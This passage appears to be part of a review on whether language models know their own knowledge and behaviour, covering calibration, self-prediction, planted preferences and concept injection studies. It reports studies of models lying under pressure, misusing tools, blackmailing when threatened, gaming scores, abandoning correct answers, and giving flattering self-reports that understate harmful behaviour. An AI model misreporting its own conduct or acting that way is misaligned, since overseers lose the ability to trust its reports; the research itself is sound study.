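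*Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compared how well people and language models predict what people will remember. Seventy-eight people read misleading sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", each after a sentence that gave context. They rated how memorable each misleading sentence was, then tried to pick those sentences out of a longer list. Their ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, but ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did not.

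Huff and Ulakci scored the models' ratings against the human participants' memory, so the models were outside observers, like the judges in Jameson and colleagues' study. The result supports the idea that people know something about their own memories that such an observer lacks. It doesn't bear on what models know about themselves, though Liu and colleagues present it as a failure of models to predict their own memory.

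### Whose performance the confidence predicts

A model's confidence may be well calibrated because it reflects the model's own abilities, or because it reflects which questions are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting tried to distinguish these explanations. They tested 20 models from seven developers, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming. Each benchmark had 421 to 1,000 questions.

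Before a model attempted a question, Moran and Whiting asked it to predict, yes or no, whether it could succeed without some extra help. For SQuAD, for example, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, they removed the passages, making it a test of general knowledge, and asked, "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?" They then looked for what they call individuated metacognition. By this they mean knowledge of one's own abilities on particular questions that goes beyond anything the models share and doesn't depend on attempting the task.

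Moran and Whiting first checked how far the models agreed about which questions were hard. Simple agreement is a poor guide because some models answer yes much more readily than others. For example, two models might rank 100 questions in exactly the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 40 and the other to the easiest 80. They disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41, though they differ only in their cut-off for answering yes. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes or no comes from a hidden continuous scale with a cut-off that varies between models, and estimates how similar the hidden scales are.

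On SQuAD, one shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The academic and legal benchmarks also had a strong shared scale and a few smaller ones. The mathematics and programming benchmarks violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

The shared sense of difficulty was only partly right. Across all SQuAD questions, its correlation with how hard the questions were for the models was 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only the questions that divided the models, those on which 10% to 90% of the models were confident and 10% to 90% were correct. Some of this fall was inevitable, because dropping the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation. But these are also the questions on which a user would most want to know which model to trust.

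The main test compared models in pairs. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If those answers reflect the models' abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. Moran and Whiting measured the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.072 on MATH and 0.025 on the harder mathematics benchmark. Much of this small effect came from pairs in which one model was both better and more confident overall. Among models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

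Moran and Whiting also shuffled the data to see what τ would be if each model's calibration were entirely its own. For each model separately, they paired its confidence on a question with its result and moved the pair to a random question. This preserved how well each model's confidence matched its performance but removed anything the models had in common. On every benchmark but MATH, τ was higher in the shuffled data than in the real data. Most of the models' calibration therefore came from what they shared. As Moran and Whiting summarize it, Claude's judgements about itself describe Gemini's performance about as well as they describe its own.

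In a final test, they asked one model per benchmark (two for SQuAD) the same yes-or-no question 20 times for each item and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with the average answer of all the models, and with a simple statistical classifier that used surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its own confidence, such as length and the number of words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the model was right.

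| Benchmark and model | Model's own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD: Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic): GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench: Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH: GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Omni-MATH: Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode: Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

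The average confidence of all the models predicted a model's performance better than its own confidence did in every row except MMLU-Pro, where the two were almost equal. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues found the opposite in people, whose own feelings of knowing predicted their performance better than the average of other people's feelings did.

Part of this contrast may reflect how alike language models are. Developers train them on much the same text, and a single scale accounted for about 68% of the variation in which SQuAD questions they got right. Two students who grew up in different places probably differ more in what they know, so each has more to know about themselves in particular. The yes-or-no format also loses information. The classifier's success on LegalBench shows that a model's reasoning can contain signs of trouble that don't appear in its answer, though the classifier had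 learned from examples of right and wrong answers and the model had not. Moran and Whiting's results therefore count against individuated self-knowledge in what models say, but leave open whether token probabilities contain more of it.

### The mathematics exception

On MATH, differences in confidence predicted differences in performance even among models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had extra training in reasoning. The median τ in these pairs was 0.129, and the effect was not statistically significant when both models or neither had the training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first, then based their reply on how the attempt had gone.

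Moran and Whiting call this a confound, since they were looking for a judgement made without doing the task. Yoon and colleagues, whom they cite, regard it as a real skill of reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues seem right if the only question is whether to trust an answer, because an attempt at the task is good evidence.

Moran and Whiting's requirement also looks strict when models are compared with people. If Koriat is right, a person with a feeling of knowing has also started on the task, by trying to retrieve the answer. A model, however, writes its attempt down. Anyone who reads the text can judge how well the attempt went, so the resulting confidence doesn't require privileged access.

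Reasoning does not always improve self-assessment. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning made models better at manipulating digits but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Training models to know what they know

Teaching a model new facts can make it worse at judging what it knows. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned seven open models on factual questions. Before and after, they asked each model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". All seven models answered more questions correctly after fine-tuning, but six became worse at predicting which ones they would get right. The worst affected, Qwen2.5-3B, gained 12 points in accuracy, while the AUC of its predictions fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely above chance. Some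 models answered "no" for facts they had just learned, and others answered "yes" for facts they did not know.

If the judgement came from looking up whether the fact was stored, as Hart's internal monitor would, adding facts should have updated the judgement automatically. The result fits better with a judgement based on cues that had been reliable before the update. Fu and colleagues also located the two abilities in different parts of the network. They garbled the subject of a question, then restored the model's normal activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back its original judgement. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the network had the strongest effect, whereas earlier research had located stored facts around one-third of the way through.

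After learning the facts, the models trained on judging whether they could answer each question. This repaired the damage, and all seven ended with a higher AUC than they had started with, while keeping most of their gains in accuracy. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues stopped a model at various points while it worked on mathematics problems and asked whether it could solve them. The further it had got, the closer its replies came to a definite yes or no. This shows that the model became more certain, but not whether its judgements became more accurate, because the researchers compared the early replies with its final yes or no, not with whether its solution was right.

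In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to answer trivia questions and judge whether they knew the answers. They asked each question in one conversation and asked whether the model knew the answer in another, so that it couldn't base its judgement on the answer it had written. A model earned one point for a correct answer and one for a correct judgement. Rewarding only the judgement would have let it score points by answering wrongly on purpose and saying it didn't know. They then made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored them, and adjusted the original's weights towards those of the copies that did best.

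They measured the result by applying the d′ formula to the claims of knowing, counting "yes, I know" as a hit when the model gets the question right and a false alarm when it gets it wrong. They tested three commercial models for comparison.

| | Correct answers | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know | d′ for claims of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 93% | 54% | 0.94 |
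| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 77% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 36% | 18% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 51% | 51% | 31% | 1.02 |

Training raised the d′ scores of all five small models, from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. The commercial models answered far more trivia questions correctly but judged their own knowledge no better than a small model after training. Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged whether it knew the answer 91% of the time, but it would have done slightly better by claiming to know every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unusually reliable when it reported knowing an answer, with only 4% of those answers wrong, but it usually knew the answer even when it reported that it didn't. This version of d′ doesn't correct for trivia accuracy, so small differences in d′ between models with very different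 accuracy mean little.

These are the most recent commercial models in the comparison, and developers have since released stronger ones. The results still show that high accuracy and good self-assessment do not always occur together in recent models, much as they did not in GPT-4.

A trained model might only have learned which questions look familiar. Park and colleagues tested for this by teaching models invented facts before training their judgement on ordinary trivia. The training also improved their judgements about the invented facts, which they had never practised judging. General knowledge of which trivia is hard seems unlikely to explain this improvement. Comparing the model directly with an outside observer would provide stronger evidence. If a second model that hadn't learned the invented facts could predict the first model's answers as well as the first model could, the training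 would not have produced self-knowledge in Moran and Whiting's sense.

### Sorting errors by Kopelman's types

Confidence scores do not distinguish a hesitant wrong answer from an elaborate invention, a difference that matters to clinicians. *The Character of Confabulation* tries to capture this difference by turning Kopelman's descriptions of spontaneous and provoked confabulation into three measurements. The spread of the model's token probabilities indicates how confidently it answers. The amount of extra detail indicates how much of a story it builds. The gap between the model's self-reported and actual confidence is used as a measure of failed self-monitoring.

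The test covered 200 trivia answers from one small model (1.5 billion parameters), with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The automatic sorting of answers agreed well with human labels on 50 examples (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With reasoning on, 66% of answers were confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked), up from at most 28% with reasoning off. Accuracy also rose, from 3% to 17%. An accuracy score alone would therefore show an improvement but not the rise in confabulation, which would probably matter more to a user who trusted the model.

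Distinguishing elaborate inventions from brief errors is useful for describing what models do, but it doesn't yet show that models have two separate kinds of confabulation, as Schnider and colleagues' patients did. A change in training that removed the elaborate inventions but not the brief errors might be comparable evidence.

Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as confabulation, either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) reserves the term for errors that persist no matter how the model is run, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes despite having the relevant information. Many of the small model's confabulations probably wouldn't meet that definition of confabulation, because switching off its reasoning turned them into refusals.

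## Models explaining and predicting their own behaviour, compared with outside observers

Researchers can check a language model's claims about its own behaviour by running the model. But as in the human studies, a high score is little evidence of self-knowledge if an outside observer would have done as well.

Researchers can test a model against stricter kinds of outside observer than they can a person. They can train a second model on records of the first one's behaviour, or use a near-copy that differs only in its random starting point. They can also ask the model the same question about AI agents in general instead of itself, which shows how much of its original answer is specific to that model.

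Research papers on machine introspection have used outside observers since at least 2022. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) credits Kadavath and colleagues with an early test of whether models predict their own knowledge better than other models can. The results were mixed but mostly positive. A 2026 review of posts on one online forum found no introspection experiment with an outside observer, but it counted only 22 posts about language models.

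### Predicting one's own answer

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of a response, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked each prediction in a separate conversation.

Without training, models predicted their own behaviour little better than always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of prompts not used in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained a different model, as an outside observer, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

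Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability cannot explain the gap. More data didn't help GPT-4o much, as its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

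The trained models also learned to predict how likely their various answers were, even though their training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated prediction would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. On a task like this, Llama's predicted probabilities for its own answers were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for the model trained to predict Llama.

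In another test, Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorised a description of its old behaviour.

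One objection is that the model may internally produce its answer and then read the prediction off it. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", for example, it could produce "Fuji" and report the second letter, "u". Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism, which they call self-simulation. It would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, because a model can't compute a whole story internally before giving a one-word reply.

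Self-simulation still gives a model information that the observer lacked, so it counts as privileged access. Whether it counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that beating an observer is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its internal states for every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody takes that as evidence that it is examining those states. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent something about its states, for instance that it guessed an answer. A model that produces "Fuji" and reads off a letter need not represent anything about how it arrived at "Fuji".

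Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the ability also has little practical use so far, because anyone who wants to know the second character can run the prompt. The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer, which matters more to users. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did so 76.5% of the time.

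Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a similar advantage in models without training in self-prediction. The models' tasks included predicting a particular word of their own response, working out which of several similar questions had produced a response, and guessing a secret word from their own clues. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

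Naphade and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.2 had to answer immediately, it could predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its prediction was closer to its eventual choice than its snap judgement on the dilemma was. They take this as definitive evidence that models have access to their longer-term behaviour. But a general idea of where careful reasoning tends to lead could produce the same result, and an outside observer might have that idea too.

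### A near-identical observer

The observers in Binder and colleagues' study had different training data, and often a different design, from the models they were predicting. Song and colleagues warn that these differences alone could make a model better than an observer at predicting itself, since every model is most similar to itself. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

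Their test compared what models say about language with the probabilities they assign to it. In the first experiment, each item was a pair of sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one was grammatical. The model's direct preference was

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability it gives to the whole sentence. Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured its stated preference from the probabilities it gave to the possible replies. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-copy.

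The first experiment found no self-advantage. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Its stated preferences did not correlate significantly better with its own direct preferences than with those of a near-copy or another model from the same family. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by about 0.03. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no self-advantage, whether the text came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense or random strings of words.

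The models answered the grammar questions well above chance, so they had understood them. Song and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge about grammar is real but separate from the knowledge it uses to produce sentences. Linguists who ask a model whether a sentence is acceptable may therefore learn little about how the model uses language.

However, the main statistical test can miss self-access, because it only detects a model's match with itself if that match is stronger than similarity alone would predict. If a model's stated preferences were a noisy copy of its own direct preferences, they would match any other model's direct preferences in proportion to how similar the two models were. The model's match with itself would fall on the same line, so the test would show no extra effect. The low correlation between stated and direct preferences within each model is therefore better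 evidence against access than the missing "same model effect" is.

Lindsey takes the two sets of results together to show that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models can, because it has access to its own learned concepts. He does not think they show that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing. This seems reasonable, but we can't tell from these studies how much of Binder and colleagues' 13-to-17-point advantage would remain if the other model were a near-copy trained on the same examples. Even a tie would be ambiguous, because a near-copy that made its prediction by simulating its own answer would usually be simulating the other model's answer too.

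### Reporting planted preferences

A model may be able to predict its choice without knowing what drove it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of causes by adapting a method from earlier work. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned models to have broad tendencies, such as seeking risks, and found that the models could describe them. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have more detailed preferences, then estimated from the models' choices how much weight each attribute carried. Adam Morris, who worked on this study, and his colleagues had estimated weights the same way in their study of people.

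Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 characters. Each character chose between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed on five attributes, and a random weight between −100 and +100 determined how much the character cared about each, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

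The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices on behalf of each character and estimated the models' weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. No conversation contained both a choice and a report, so a model could not infer its weights from earlier choices in the same conversation.

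| Correlation of reported weights with weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, never taught the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights that the fine-tuned models used. The near-zero correlations show that common sense about what buyers like explains very little of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Using random weights also helps address an objection to Betley and colleagues' work. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked behaviour such as writing unsafe code with descriptions of it. That text is unlikely to contain similar links for randomly chosen preferences,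 such as one between Macbeth and low ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights by showing them the correct ones for half the characters, and tested them on the other half. They also introduced 100 new characters whose preferences they had not planted, so the models had to use their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The training improved reports about these native preferences slightly more than reports about the planted ones.

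Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models' correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across nine attributes and then averaged them, whereas Plunkett and colleagues give one correlation for hundreds of attributes belonging to different characters.

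A more serious problem is that the model was not compared with an observer that had the same information. An observer can infer a good deal about five weights from fifty choices, so a second model trained on Macbeth's choices might have reported the weights just as well. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes anything a stronger model could work out from the first model's training data, so these reports would probably not qualify, however accurate they were.

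Comparison with an outside observer was even more important for the native preferences, because models share much of their common sense and another model might have guessed GPT-4o's ideas about Jean Valjean's breakfast. Some of the improvement could also have come from learning to report weights on the researchers' scale. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that fine-tuning may have taught the models to report the preferences at the same time as it taught them to act on them. They did show that a model can turn preferences it has absorbed from examples into fairly accurate numbers, which is useful even if an observer could do the same.

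### Describing tendencies across many situations

Developers are more likely to ask how a model tends to behave than how it weighs a factor such as ceiling height. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know how they tend to behave, and compared their answers with those of several kinds of observer. They studied nine models from six companies. They ran three of these, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, counting each setting as a separate entry, for twelve in total.

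Some of the nine evaluations measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, showed demographic bias in decisions such as loan approvals, or chose an answer it believed was wrong because it scored more points. Others tested whether the model would lie under pressure, misuse tools, break an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or resort to actions such as blackmail when its goals were threatened. One measured knowledge of academic subjects.

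Each evaluation covered a range of conditions. In the test of giving in to objections, for example, each academic subject was a condition, and its rate was the share of correct answers the model abandoned. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model that correctly predicted it would give in more often on law than on chemistry would score well even if it underestimated both rates.

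No predictor could expect a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are themselves uncertain. If a model truly gives in on 30% of questions in a subject and researchers try 20 questions, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve:

ceiling = √reliability

The researchers used simulation to estimate reliability, the correlation expected between two repeats of the same measurements. They excluded any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a noise ceiling of about 0.71. They also excluded cases in which a model never misbehaved, because its rates then contained no differences to predict. Without a noise ceiling, a low correlation could mean either that a model lacks self-knowledge or that the researchers measured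 its behaviour too roughly to tell.

The table shows the average correlations. The observers in the last two columns were the other models, each answering about itself, and a fixed outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Information given | Model about itself | Same model about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | not tested |
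| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | not tested | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | not tested |

When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost worthless, scoring 0.04, partly because they often denied that they would misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time in every subject, and Blandfort and Pawar scored constant predictions as zero. The low score therefore reflects both ignorance and unwillingness to admit misbehaviour, and the researchers say their experiments can't fully separate the two.

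Seeing the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24, about a quarter of what the noise ceiling allowed in the typical case. But the models did just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". The correlation was about 0.03 higher for the general question, well within the margin of error. So the basis for the models' predictions of their own behaviour didn't depend on the question being about them.

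The other models' average scored higher, at 0.35, but it had an unfair advantage over a single answer because averaging several answers cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison correlates each model's predictions with its own behaviour (0.27) and then with each other model's behaviour (0.25). Models' descriptions of themselves therefore fitted other models nearly as well as they fitted the models giving them.

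This would be unsurprising if the models all behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know about each one. They took the correlation r between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, divided it by the noise ceiling c, and calculated

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

The share was only about 0.04 for academic knowledge because models find the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge could hardly have helped there. On the airline tests it was as high as 0.97, yet self-predictions made with the exact questions had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. These tests are weak evidence, though, because they had just seven conditions each and the models saw only the start of what could become a long exchange with a customer.

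The best predictor overall was the average behaviour of the other models (a correlation of 0.53), which didn't require asking the model anything. Other people's accuracy was also the best predictor in Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues' study of memory. Self-predictions based on the exact questions added a little to what the other models' average predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12). This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but a model might add as much just by being good at reading the questions.

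Showing a model its own record didn't reveal any special insight either. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same record than the model did, and models predicted no better from their own records than from other models' records.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, Blandfort and Pawar compared models' estimates of their own rates with their estimates for AI agents in general. Models put their own rates 15 points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but they had predicted beforehand that models would understate their harmful behaviour. The understatement was largest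 for tool misuse, where self-reports were 42 points too low on average.

Stronger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports had a correlation only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which includes improvements large enough to matter. The stronger models did seem to have a better idea of how AI assistants behave, but this helped them predict the smaller models about as much as it helped them predict themselves.

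Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement did not carry over to most other kinds of question.

### Explanations that help an observer

Even a model that predicts itself badly might give explanations that help an observer predict it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with short profiles, such as a description of a patient who may have heart disease. A model judged the case and explained its judgement. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would say about a real patient from the same dataset who differed in one or two details. It made one guess without the explanation and one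 with it.

Mayne and colleagues scored the explanations by the share of the predictor's errors that they removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases covering health, business and ethics, the models' average gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

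Any sensible explanation might produce such gains, so they don't show that the models have special knowledge of themselves. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
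| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, and the confidence intervals all excluded zero. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, which its explanation could draw on. The Gemma models do not write such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

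Another model's explanation produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so the differences are small and most of the benefit came from hearing a plausible reason for the answer. The observers were also fairly weak. Like a second shopper who happened to pick the same stockings, they had no record of how the first model usually decided. They also all came from other model families, so Song and colleagues' objection about similarity applies here too.

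In the study by Mayne and colleagues, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reported less encouraging results for behaviour that was harder to explain. An AI investigator searched models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. When asked to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and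 "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer these questions about themselves, then trained each on the same number of questions about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no such training and only read the conversation, was about as accurate as the trained models or slightly better.

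They also had models explain their behaviour in their own words and measured whether this helped a predictor, much as Mayne and colleagues had done. Before training, the explanations didn't help. After training, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Why the results differ

These studies gave models different things to report and compared them with different observers.

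| Study | What the model reported | Observer | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Different model trained on the same behaviour | 13 to 17 points |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or challenge would change its answer | Different model trained on the same behaviour | None |
| Naphade and colleagues | Its own words, choices and clues | Other models without special training | Small |
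| Song and colleagues | Its preferences between sentences or words | Near-identical models | None |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights behind its choices | None with the same data | Unknown |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour across situations | The same model asked about AI agents in general, and others | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for a judgement | Model from another family that gave the same answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
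| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of editing a prompt | Different model trained on the same data | None |

The model had the largest advantage when it could work out the answer by briefly simulating itself, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is the crucial difference. A model computes the second character of its answer, or something close to it, whenever it processes the prompt, and training can teach it to report the result. But answering a single question never requires it to compute how often it gives in to objections about law. That rate depends on many separate conversations, so the model would have to have learned it beforehand, and ordinary training does not reward learning it.

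The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference between the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study and those in Karvonen and colleagues'. Mayne and colleagues' heart patients were described by a short list of details, which usually included the model's reasons. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour, whose cause might be something nobody would think to mention, such as the name of a parameter. The human studies differ in a similar way. In some, the possible causes were attributes laid out in a table, while in another the cause was the position of a pair of stockings.

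Task differences alone do not explain why Karvonen and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues. Li's team trained the same two models to predict whether removing a planted hint would change their answers, and found that each model had an advantage over the other in predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had found no advantage with hints in a different pair of models. Or the wider range of behaviour in their own study may require more training data, because both models must learn the target's general habits before either could benefit from access to itself. If that is right, the model trained on itself should become the better predictor as the number of examples grows well beyond the roughly 24,000 that Karvonen and colleagues used.

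## Reports on internal states that experimenters have altered

Comparing a model with outside observers can show that it has information they lack, but not which internal state its report depends on. Researchers can test whether a report depends on a particular state more directly by altering that state, as Lindsey did when he injected concepts into Claude's activations.

### How concept injection works

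A language model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and its activations at any layer form a vector, which is a long list of numbers. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. He then subtracted its average activations for the same prompt about other words:

v = a(bread) − a(average)

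While the model read and answered a question, he added this vector to its activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection, and the later layers carry on from h′ instead of h.

The model was told that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Naming the concept is less impressive than detecting the injection. A strong "bread" vector makes a model likely to write "bread" whatever the topic, so a model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with the most likely word without having recognised anything. But the vector has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so a model that says yes only when there is an injection has presumably registered something about its own state before answering, which is the hardest of Lindsey's criteria to test.

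A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then remarked that this was odd. It had noticed the injection by reading its own words, which any other reader could have done.

Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the vectors at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. To check whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 more agreeable, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

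The successes were fragile. The model usually failed to notice weak injections, and strong ones dominated its response. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it remarked that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the model denied an injection while showing its effects: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey did not explain injection and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

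Lindsey also injected random vectors, which had no particular meaning, at a higher strength. The model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. It named things like mirrors, water and Pennsylvania, and Lindsey found no pattern in its answers. This raised the possibility that a model could detect an injection without being able to identify it.

### Noticing that something is odd

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts to test this possibility on two very large open models. The table leaves out garbled and off-topic answers.

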